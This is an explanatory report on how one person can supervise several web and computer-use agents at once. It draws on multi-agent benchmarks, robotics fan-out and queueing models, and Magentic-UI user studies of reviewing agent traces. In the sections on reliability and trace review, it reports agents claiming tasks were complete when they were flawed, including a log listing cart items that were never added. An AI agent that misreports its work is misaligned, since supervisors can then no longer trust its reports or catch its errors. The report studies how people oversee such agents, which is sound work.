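# Human Supervision of Several Web and Computer-Use Agents Running in Parallel

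## What it means to supervise several browser agents

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. A browser agent does this on web pages, where it might search for flights, fill in a form or add items to a shopping basket. Developers have mostly deployed these agents one at a time. But a run can last from a minute or two to most of an hour, and a person with other tasks to hand over has little reason to wait for the first agent to finish before starting a second. Parallel agents are two or more agents running at the same time for the same person, each in its own tab, browser or virtual machine (a software imitation of a whole computer). The supervisor is the person responsible for them.

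A person who books a flight by hand sees every page because they have to click through it. When they supervise an agent booking it instead, they see only what they choose to look at, and with four agents running they will miss most of what happens. The practical questions are how many agents one person can supervise, what the interface has to show, and where to place checks so that someone sees a mistake before it takes effect. Few experiments have put one person in charge of several web agents at once. Much of the evidence comes from people working with a single agent or from related fields such as parallel coding, and it does not always apply to supervising several web agents.

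Suppose a person starts four agents one evening. One books a flight and a hotel for next month, another fills in a housing-benefit form, a third compares prices for a washing machine, and the last orders dinner. Mistakes in some of these tasks are much more serious than in others. A bad price comparison means a second look and a wrong dinner wastes a few pounds, but a non-refundable flight on the wrong day might cost hundreds. A wrong income figure on the benefits form could go unnoticed for months before the benefits office asks for its money back.

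### The loop inside one agent

In a computer-use agent, a language model receives the current state of the page and chooses an action. Software carries out that action in the browser, and the resulting page becomes the next input. The loop repeats until the model ends the run or the run hits a limit on steps or time.

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a benchmark report from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, includes a toy spreadsheet task that takes only a few turns. The task is to fill in the June total in cell C5 and save. The screenshot shows June figures of 130, 52 and 18 for paper, ink and tape, with an empty cell below them. The model returns a click at screen coordinates (210, 237), which lands on the empty cell, and then the keystrokes 200 and Enter. The cell fills, and the model calls a tool named "finish". Booking a flight follows the same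 structure but takes many more turns, and prices can change during the run.

Some agents work from screenshots, and others read the page's code. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with models from early 2026. With the same model, pass rates were 21 to 51 percentage points lower for screenshot-only agents. The best models of December 2026 manage well on screenshots alone, and sometimes they have to. Office for the web, for example, draws much of its interface as an image, so the page code does not give an agent the spreadsheet grid. A screenshot agent works from the same picture a supervisor would see, while an agent that reads code may act on text that never appears on the screen.

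*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides any such system into the model, the environment (here, the websites), the user who delegates the task, and the harness, which is the software that manages the model's context and actions. The harness defines the available actions, handles passwords, retries failed steps and stops runs at the points that require approval. Because a supervisor works through the harness and never directly with the model, two products that use the same model can be very different to supervise. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. This warning matters more with four runs, because the button doesn't help with the three that nobody is watching.

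### Two ways of running agents in parallel

The four evening tasks are independent, so no agent waits for another or needs its results. Only the person knows that the flight, the hotel and the dinner are all paid from the same bank account.

Alternatively, the user can give a single task to a manager agent, an AI agent that divides the task among subagents, follows their progress and reports back. The user may then have five agents at work while having communicated with only one.

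"Multi-Agent Computer Use" (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a system, MACU, that works this way. Its manager is a language model that reads the instruction and writes a plan as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of subtasks joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that B cannot start until A has finished, and no path of arrows leads back to where it began. One test task was to collect details of five Hong Kong restaurants from Google Maps and enter them in a spreadsheet. Its graph has five parallel lookups, each with an arrow to the subtask that fills in the spreadsheet.

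The system then starts a subagent on each subtask whose predecessors are all complete. In the main experiments, up to four subagents run at once, each on its own virtual machine. When a subagent finishes, the manager reads its answer and last screenshots, picks out files that later subtasks will need, and may send the subagent back with a changed instruction. The manager can also revise the graph up to ten times by adding or removing subtasks, rewriting the instructions of one that has not started, or cancelling one that is running. At the end, the manager writes a single answer for the user.

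Revisions to the plan matter more than the initial plan. On 36 desktop tasks with a very small subagent model, success was 25.0% without a manager's plan, 27.8% with a fixed plan, and 58.3% with ten revisions. On Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks, the manager changed the plan during about three quarters of the tasks. A person who approved the plan at the start would therefore often have approved a different plan from the one that ran.

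Koh and colleagues report gains of 3.4 to 25.5 percentage points over a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the manager and Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, as the subagent.

| Benchmark | Success, one agent | Success, MACU | Median minutes, one agent | Median minutes, MACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 43.8% | 48.5% | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 52.2% | 55.6% | 18.5 | 33.6 |
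| WebTailBench-v2 (multi-step web tasks) | 20.8% | 29.5% | 39.0 | 55.2 |
| Odysseys (long web tasks) | 8.5% | 34.0% | 162.4 | 110.3 |

The extra agents slowed the work on two of the four benchmarks. Gains in success were largest on tasks that split naturally into separate searches, such as the price-comparison tasks in WebTailBench-v2, where success rose from 3.7% to 33.9%. Some of the gain remained without a stronger manager model to direct the weak subagent. With Qwen in both roles, success on Odysseys still reached 32.0%, but the gain on OSWorld and Online-Mind2Web shrank to about a percentage point or less.

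The advantage over a single agent can disappear when the subagents are more capable. In *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran MACU on Odysseys with Qwen3.7-Plus. MACU completed 50.5% of the tasks, while the model alone completed 55.0%. They attribute this mainly to the lack of any way to merge the live states of two virtual machines, although text and files can move freely between them. If one subagent has signed in to an airline's site and another has filled in the passenger details elsewhere, one of them has to redo its work. Their own system passes all live state along a single line of agents and uses the others only to bring back information. It reached 67.0%. But they also found that most tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a newer desktop benchmark, gain nothing from being split.

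No human supervised these runs. The results are evidence about when several agents outperform one, but not about whether a person could have followed what the agents were doing.

By late 2026, ordinary products include agents of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that ChatGPT Work and Codex offer computer use, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have Chrome extensions. TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* reports that Decodo rated 45 agents on ten capabilities, giving Claude for Chrome 18 points out of 20 and the ChatGPT Chrome Extension 14. Several agents built into browsers earned full marks for "cross-tab awareness", which is one agent's ability to work with several tabs. A product can have it without helping its user keep several agents apart. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, does let one user run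 several sessions side by side.

### How reliable the agents are

In the original study of WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, the best agent completed 14.41% of tasks, while people completed 78.24%, according to Zhu and Cai. At the end of 2026, how well agents perform depends heavily on the kind of task.

Browser agents are close to reliable at clearly specified tasks on sites that work as expected. Artificial Analysis gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Several of the models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. The remaining errors are mostly misreadings, which caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points in the seven models that the firm audited. The firm considers other public browser benchmarks nearly saturated too.

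Agents do much worse on everyday errands. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 77 requests of the kind people actually make, including shopping and travel planning. It judges whether the delivered work meets all the main requirements and whether the cited web pages support it. The best agents, running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, passed 54.55%. They worked from a command line, so the figure does not measure browser use alone, and many of the lost points came from claims that the cited pages did not fully support. ShellBench, another test of everyday tasks that is not specific to browsers, gave a similar result. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that agents with leading models fail to complete about four tasks in ten.

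The gap probably comes partly from the vagueness of ordinary requests and partly from the websites. Yin and colleagues ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal site and once on a copy with a small fault that a competent user could work around, such as a temporary server error or a decoy record. The faults cut the agents' pass rates by 22.9 points on average, while people's first-attempt pass rate on a subset of the tasks fell by 10.0 points. The agents ran on models from early 2026, and newer ones may well cope better. Purchases were the weakest category in Decodo's ratings, at 0.43 points out of 2, because agents often reached the checkout but could not complete the order.

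Human performance is also an imperfect standard for judging agents. In *CAP* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks span 2 to 14 websites, the best agent fully succeeded 8.0% of the time and the human participants 10.0%.

Benchmark scores can also be too high or too low. In *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 points below their developers' reported results on live websites under a stricter check that included the site's database. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong.

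All of these tests score one agent on one task, but a supervisor cares about the whole set. Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes on 50 of the 52 office tasks. If four independent agents each had that chance of a clean run, all four would come out right about 85% of the time (0.96⁴). At the best EverydayBench rate, the figure is about 9% (0.545⁴), and on average roughly two of the four results would need fixing. The real odds for a flight, a form, a price list and a dinner presumably lie somewhere between. The agents' errors are also probably not fully independent, since four copies of the same model are likely to misread the same sort of page. Rerunning a failed task may not help, because for four of the models that Artificial Analysis tested, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong at every attempt.

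### The supervisor's five jobs

The person with four agents has to instruct them, watch them, choose which one to attend to, intervene, and check the results.

Instructing an agent is harder than it looks because even a short request contains many conditions. Huang and colleagues needed an average of 7.6 success criteria per request, including some that the user would expect but never state. "Book me a flight to Lisbon on the 14th" leaves out the latest acceptable arrival, the luggage and the highest acceptable price. A person supervising one agent can add these details during the run. With four agents, any missing detail is likely to lead to a question or a wrong booking later, perhaps while the person is busy with something else.

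How closely a person can watch an agent depends on its pace, which varies widely. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that GPT-6 Astra can fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis estimates that the model takes 1.5 minutes on an average office task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a simulated figure of roughly 40 minutes per task for the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. The dinner order could finish before the person has looked at it, and the travel booking might run too long for anyone to sit through.

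The only job that supervising several agents adds is choosing which one to attend to. Suppose the benefits agent has stopped to ask about last year's income while the food agent is about to pay for the wrong dish. The benefits form matters more, but it can wait, so the person should stop the payment first. To make that choice, the person has to know what both agents are doing at that moment, even though the food agent hasn't asked for anything.

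An intervention is any act by which the supervisor changes a run, such as pausing it, correcting it, rejecting an action or stopping it. In a takeover, the supervisor operates the agent's browser directly and may later hand it back. The value of an intervention depends on its timing, since a wrong travel date is easy to correct in the search box but expensive to correct after payment. Supervisors cannot count on the product to stop at the right moment. In Decodo's study, more than half of the agents that could handle multi-step workflows had no documented safeguard before irreversible actions.

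The person checks the work last, using the trace, which is the agent's record of its plan, actions, stated reasons and screenshots. An agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence. In Artificial Analysis' tests, 349 of the 400 completed attempts that lost points still ended with a report that the work was done. Silent errors, which produce no visible sign of failure, are the hardest to catch. If the benefits agent misreads a 3 as an 8 on a payslip, the form accepts the number and the site displays its usual confirmation. The person will find the mistake only by comparing the figure with the payslip.

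## How many agents one person can look after

In the early 2000s, robots could already work alone for short periods, so one operator could in principle run several, and robotics researchers were asking how many. Their answer depends on how long a machine can work without help and how much of a person's time it takes when it needs help. The experiments below used robots, drones and missiles, mostly in simulation. The figures for browser agents are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

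### The basic formula

A robot that nobody attends to usually works well at first and then less well, as it meets obstacles or runs out of instructions. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used this decline to define neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again, including the time to understand the situation and decide what to do. Fan-out is the number of robots, or agents, that one person can keep usefully at work:

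fan-out = NT/IT + 1

NT/IT is the number of interactions that fit into one robot's neglect time, and the 1 counts the robot itself. Suppose a browser agent works acceptably for 6 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. During those 6 minutes the person can help six other agents, so the fan-out is 7. If an agent does nothing while it waits for an answer, at most six of the seven are working at any moment.

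Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat this number as an upper limit, and only for identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, they ask whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the others. The four evening tasks show why that matters. With these invented figures, in minutes, one of the agents fails the test:

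| Agent | Neglect time | Interaction time | Time the other three may need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight and hotel | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Benefits form | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Price comparison | 15 | 1 | 7 |
| Dinner | 3 | 1 | 7 |

One person may struggle to look after these four agents, even though their average neglect time of 9 minutes and interaction time of 2 minutes give a fan-out of 5.5 agents. The dinner agent can go only 3 minutes without attention, and the other three may need 7 minutes of attention between them. The dinner agent could order the wrong dish while the person is still looking for a payslip.

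Neglect time also depends on how good the work has to be, because performance falls below a stricter standard sooner. The same agent can have a long neglect time when it is comparing prices and a very short one when it is about to pay.

### Adding waiting time

The basic formula has the person respond the moment a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT):

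fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. In the browser example, suppose the supervisor takes a minute to notice that an agent has stopped and to remember what it was doing. Fan-out falls from 7 to 6/(1 + 1) + 1 = 4. If the supervisor also spends two minutes at each stop checking the agent's work, it falls to 6/(1 + 1 + 2) + 1 = 2.5. Cummings and Mitchell count reorienting as part of interaction time, but the result is the same because the two times are added together in the denominator.

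The formula is stricter than a simple time budget because it counts all the time an agent sits stopped before the supervisor notices as time the agent should have received, even though the supervisor is free to do something else. The result is therefore better read as the number of agents a person can keep working well than the number that would fill their day. Waiting time also tends to rise with the number of agents, so a waiting time measured with four agents will probably be too low for eight.

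### When several agents stop at once

Both formulas use averages. With perfectly regular timing, each of seven agents would stop just as the supervisor finished with the previous one, and neither the supervisor nor the agents would wait. In practice, several agents will sometimes stop at once, and at other times none will need help.

The machine-repair model from queueing theory describes this situation. One mechanic looks after several machines that break down at random, and any machine that breaks down while the mechanic is busy has to wait. The supervisor is the mechanic and the agents are the machines. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* applies a queueing model to one operator supervising a mixed team of air, surface and underwater vehicles.

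In the standard version, working times and interaction times both follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. With N agents, the share of time in which the supervisor has nothing to do is

P₀ = 1 / Σ [N!/(N − n)!] × (IT/NT)ⁿ, where n runs from 0 to N.

For seven agents with a neglect time of 6 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, the sum is 5.40 and P₀ is 0.185, so the supervisor is busy about 81% of the time and completes 0.815 interactions a minute. Each agent gets a turn every 7/0.815 = 8.6 minutes on average. It works for 6 of those minutes and gets help for 1, so it waits for about 1.6 minutes.

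| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait (minutes) | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 64% | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 74% | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 81% | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 3.5 | 5.7 |

With ten agents instead of seven, the wait more than doubles and the number of working agents rises by less than one. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies found that operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit in this example is five agents, although the basic formula allows seven.

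An average wait of 1.6 minutes would often be harmless for a robot standing in a corridor, but a live web page can change while an agent waits. A bank may end the session after a few minutes without activity, and an airline may raise the fare or sell the last seat. The agent then has to sign in again or repeat the search, which takes time and may produce another question for the supervisor. Some waits are also much longer than the average. With seven agents and a first-come, first-served queue, the supervisor takes more than five minutes to get to about 6% of stops. In the model, the supervisor is at the screen the whole time, so agents will wait longer for someone who takes breaks.

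### What happened when people ran more robots

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the theory with "robo-races", in which groups of eight people competed for prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets in an unmapped maze. Fan-out was the average number of robots in motion. It was 1.46 with robots that stopped at obstacles and 5.11 with robots that could plan a path around nearby ones. In a maze with fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots was 9.09. With the same planning robots and task, a smaller display that forced people to scroll reduced fan-out from 5.11 to 3.97.

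Speed also reduced fan-out. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, which means people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Faster browser agents should have a similar effect because they reach their next question sooner, but this isn't necessarily bad for the user. If an agent works twice as fast but asks the same questions, neglect time in the running example drops from 6 minutes to 3 and fan-out from 7 to 4. In the ideal case, the person still handles one question a minute and finishes just as many tasks, with fewer agents to keep track of.

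These races measured how many robots were moving, which is not quite the same as how much useful work they did. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) measured results. Twelve people ran teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. They sent the robots into a maze to collect objects, found a city on a map before each pickup, and had to get every robot out before the session ended.

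The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight brought back only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also lost significantly more robots than teams of two and four. The best size was between four and six, depending on how much a lost robot mattered compared with a collected object. Buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day is something like losing a robot, so a person who worries about such losses should run fewer browser agents than one who only wants to get the most tasks done.

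The time people spent on each interaction hardly changed with team size. But in larger teams they got worse at choosing which robot to help next, even though the screen showed a warning beside each robot that needed input. Supervising several agents adds the job of choosing which one to attend to, and this result is direct evidence that the job becomes harder as the number of agents grows.

Crandall and Cummings also checked whether the formulas could have predicted the best team size. The basic version's answer depended on which sessions the measurements came from. People with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened neglect times, while people with eight left them alone for longer. The version with waiting time was more consistent, but its estimates were too low. Neither reliably gave the observed four to six, so I would be wary of estimating how many browser agents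 a person can supervise by timing them with only one.

The largest source of delay is probably inattention. In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and the other with thirteen. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they had to queue, 82 seconds while the operator worked out and sent a solution, and 264 seconds when the operator had failed to notice a problem. Including waiting time lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67% in the busier session, depending on the software's level of assistance.

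More assistance didn't always help. One version of the software predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Even with the most automated version, which armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, the estimate fell by 36%. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak. The finding about long delays from not noticing is more convincing, because these delays made up most of the waiting time in both the quiet and the busy sessions.

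Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared nine results from drone, missile and air traffic studies. The largest number that one person handled effectively rose with automation:

| Work done by the software, besides basic flight control | Most vehicles per person |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Help with either navigation or mission decisions | 2 |
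| Help with both, mostly through proposals for the person to approve | 4–5 |
| Navigation without approval, at most with a chance to veto | 8–12 |

The top figure comes from missiles that fly one way at high speed and leave the operator little to do except choose targets. In that experiment, 42 US Navy personnel handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and their performance fell significantly at 16. An agent filling in a benefits form needs much more supervision. The comparison also covers very different tasks, and their levels of automation were assigned afterwards. The paper warns that people who can only veto decisions are more likely to let a wrong one through, so a person who handles more vehicles may supervise them less well.

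More recent work still finds limits on how many vehicles one person can manage. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which operators with extensive control tasks worked well with two drones, but even experienced ones had trouble with three or more in complex settings. In an early trial of the paper's own search-and-rescue system, the drones produced so many alerts that operators often missed important advice. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) presents a model in which each added vehicle brings a smaller gain until the total starts to fall. The turning point varies a great deal between tasks, but I think the pattern is likely to hold for web agents too.

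### Directing agents one by one

Kolling, Walker and colleagues, in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, consider the operator's effort. Zhou (2025) summarises their point in *OrchVis*, a proposal for an interface to teams of AI agents. Directing k groups of agents individually takes effort of at least O(k), which means that the effort grows at least in proportion to k, so twice as many agents require at least twice the work. In the running example, each agent takes 1 minute of the supervisor's time out of every 7, so seven agents use up all of it. A better interface can reduce the effort per agent, but the total still grows with every agent added.

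The effort can grow faster than that if the tasks depend on each other. If separate agents book the flight and the hotel, a new flight date means new hotel dates, and if the hotel is full, the person may have to reconsider the flight. But some instructions take the same effort however many agents there are. For example, the person can say "Don't spend more than £100 without asking me" once for all of them.

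Zhou proposes a manager agent for this reason. That should cut the number of instructions, but the proposal includes no user study, and somebody still has to judge whether the flight and the hotel are right. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, likewise describes allocating attention as the central concern in overseeing AI agents, whereas earlier systems were organised around commands.

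### Where the comparison with web agents breaks down

The theory works best when a robot's decline is easy to see. The robots in Olsen and Wood's races stopped when they could make no more progress, which clearly marked the end of their useful activity. Web agents sometimes stop too, for instance to ask for a password. But they can also misread a page and finish the task without showing any sign of the mistake.

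Olsen and Goodrich noticed a version of this problem in robots: a robot may be getting closer to its target at full speed while driving into a dead end, so it looks effective until it has to turn back. A web agent may never turn back and, as in the office tests, may still report success. Suppose an agent enters a wrong income figure after 2 minutes and reports success after 10. A log of its stops gives a neglect time of 10 minutes and, with 1 minute of interaction, a fan-out of 11. If neglect time is measured only up to the error, it is 2 minutes and fan-out is 3. When agents report trouble less often, a person will therefore appear able to manage more of them.

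Zhou notes that users tend to examine an agent's process only when the result looks wrong, so they may not discover the difference by themselves. Waiting time from inattention could then be far longer than the roughly four minutes in the drone experiment, and for the benefits form it could last for months.

A second difficulty is that supervisors change how long agents run. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they failed, which consistently gave values that were too high. In use, people redirected robots before the robots reached dead ends, and gave them short trips because they didn't trust them with long ones. Benchmark runs with no supervisor could overstate the neglect time of web agents in the same way. Some early interventions will be useful, but others may interrupt an agent that would have recovered on its own. Sycara (2016) points out that, under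 the theory, neglect should make performance worse, whereas some robot swarms do better when the operator delays a command. It is an open question whether web agents ever benefit from being left alone.

Fan-out also assumes a steady supply of work. Olsen and Wood use the term task saturation for when extra robots have nothing useful to do. Someone with four errands for the evening doesn't need seven agents. Fan-out is a more important limit for an office worker who starts a new task whenever one finishes, and who will also have a growing pile of finished work to check.

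That checking may take longer than all the steering. An agent might fill in the benefits form in 12 minutes and ask two questions that take a minute each to answer. Ignoring delays, fan-out is (12 + 2)/2 = 7. If the person then spends 10 minutes comparing the form with payslips and bank statements, each run takes 12 minutes of their time and fan-out drops to (12 + 12)/12 = 2. If the agent asked no questions, fan-out would rise only to 2.2. Halving the checking time instead would raise it to about 2.7.

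## How well people can check an agent's work from its record

A better trace could shorten the 10 minutes of checking in the benefits-form example and make the supervisor more likely to spot a misread payslip. Research so far supports faster checking more clearly than it supports better error detection.

Most of the direct evidence comes from three small studies of Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype. People ran three web tasks at the same time in one study and judged finished runs one by one in the other two.

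### What Magentic-UI shows

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen with three parts: a list of sessions on the left, the text of the open session in the middle, and the browser that the agent controls on the right. The user types a request, and a lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in everyday language. In a check called plan approval, the user can add, delete or rewrite steps, and the agent starts only once they accept the plan.

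During the run, the text panel lists each action under its plan step, along with the agent's stated reason. When a step is complete, the interface collapses its actions into a short summary that the user can expand. The browser panel shows the page live, and the system saves screenshots at regular intervals. An icon beside each action opens the matching screenshot, so the user can check, for example, whether a pizza went into the cart. The run ends with a final answer, and the user can ask follow-up questions about it.

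In Magentic-UI, users can pause the agent, type a correction or take over the browser. The lead agent can also hand them a step, such as solving a CAPTCHA. Before an action that may be irreversible, the agent waits for the user to approve or reject it, a check called action confirmation. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, users can require confirmation for every action. They switch between tasks in the session list, which marks any session that needs their input.

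Microsoft released a successor in May 2026. According to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, the new version still shows the agent's reasoning and actions, lets users take over, and includes approvals. The team redesigned the browser and chat views after user studies to make the agent's actions easier to follow. The announcement gives no figures on whether people catch more errors with the new views.

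### Running three tasks at once

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 employees of a large technology firm an hour with Magentic-UI. All of them knew AI agents, but none had used this one. After a demonstration and a practice task, each person ran three tasks at once:

- add a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown to the cart
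- find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site and save the names and links in an alphabetical file
- work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets, over four visits

Participants could edit plans, step in and try again, so the results below reflect the work of both the person and the agent. Some participants changed their plan after the first answer, and the researchers counted each version separately.

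| Task | Correct | Acceptable | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 8 | – | 1 | 5 |
| Tuna recipes | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 | 1 |

Of the finished attempts, 1 of 9 went wrong on the pizza task, 5 of 10 on the recipe task and 10 of 12 on the aquarium task.

The one pizza error involved a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

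In most of the wrong recipe files, the agent had not scrolled down to the examples in the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. This kind of error is hard to find in a trace because a trace lists what the agent did, so it has no entry for a recipe the agent never reached.

The most common error in the aquarium task was that the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it. This happened in six attempts. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could get different prices. Only two people noticed this assumption, one after a prompt from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching that task at the right moment. Someone running three tasks can watch only one live view at a time, so catching an error this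 way depends largely on luck.

People also differed in how much they checked. Four concentrated on the final result, and another four looked further only if something in the output seemed wrong. The second habit saves time but misses errors that don't show in the output. Some people didn't follow up even when they had doubts. One noticed that the agent had not taken its aquarium prices from the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

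Mozannar and colleagues, who report on the same sessions, found that three quarters of the participants considered the system easy to use, so a confusing interface probably doesn't fully explain the missed errors. People supervising three web agents let consequential errors through, but nobody in the study ran the tasks one at a time, so it is unclear how many of those errors they would have caught with a single agent.

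### Three ways to summarise a finished run

Participants found the Magentic-UI trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter displays. Twelve employees, eight of whom had taken part in the multitasking study, imagined returning to a finished task and having to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. The questions came from AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web research tasks with known answers. The researchers made the displays by hand, which let them test the designs before building software to generate them.

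The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The cited summary briefly justified the answer and outlined the process, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed requirements and assumptions separately. Requirements were conditions that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. For example, if the task was to find a train fare for a Friday, one requirement was that the search covered Friday. Assumptions were choices the agent made that affected the answer, such as assuming that a family would bring no guests when pricing a museum membership. All the displays highlighted the important part of each screenshot, and the full trace remained available beside them.

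| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average review time, wrong answers | Average review time, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 min | 6.5 min |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 4.9 min | 6.5 min |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 min | 8.7 min |

The ranking is only suggestive. Each display came with its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so differences in question difficulty could have produced the same pattern. One flowchart question asked for Yellowstone hikes that at least three people with children had recommended, which is tedious to verify with any display. The numbers are also small, as the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23.

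People's written and spoken comments while judging are more informative. Half of them justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Four accepted answers simply because supporting evidence was present, and some did not open every screenshot when a point had several. The flowchart was probably the riskiest display in this respect because it showed the agent's approach clearly but omitted most of the detail about how each step went.

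With the specification, some participants felt cut off from the process and went back to the full trace to understand it. This happened eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary. But the specification did show what the agent had been unable to find. One participant said that the other two displays conveyed confidence in the result when there wasn't any.

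Preferences also varied so much that every display, including the full trace, was one person's favourite and another's last choice. On average, people liked the full trace least, but the eight who ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put it first.

Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand. Their average estimates were between 7 and 8 minutes, about as long as the reviews took. The comparison is rough, because the review times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, and the scale for estimates stopped at "10+". Still, it suggests that a thorough check can use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

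### A redesigned interface

For a more controlled test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the full trace and added the requirements and assumptions underneath the answer. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it had not found enough information, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Clicking an item scrolled to the matching text and screenshot and highlighted both.

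Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Half of the agent's answers in each set were wrong, and all came from real GPT-5 runs. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use a browser freely. They answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. The formula includes a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences:

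g = (M₁ − M₂)/s × (1 − 3/(4df − 1))

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and the ordinary display, s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and df is the number of observations minus two. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the ordinary one. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by s, which is 61.7, gives −0.67. With 26 judgements, the correction factor is 0.97, so g is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

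| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per run, all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The speed-up in finding errors is medium-sized, but its confidence interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no speed-up. The rise in misplaced confidence is the largest effect, and its interval only just excludes zero. Some of the judgements behind both estimates came from the same person, so the intervals understate the uncertainty.

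People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display, a small gain over 35 with the ordinary one. The reported averages imply that they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from right answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one. With both displays, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and those who did were more confident when using the new display.

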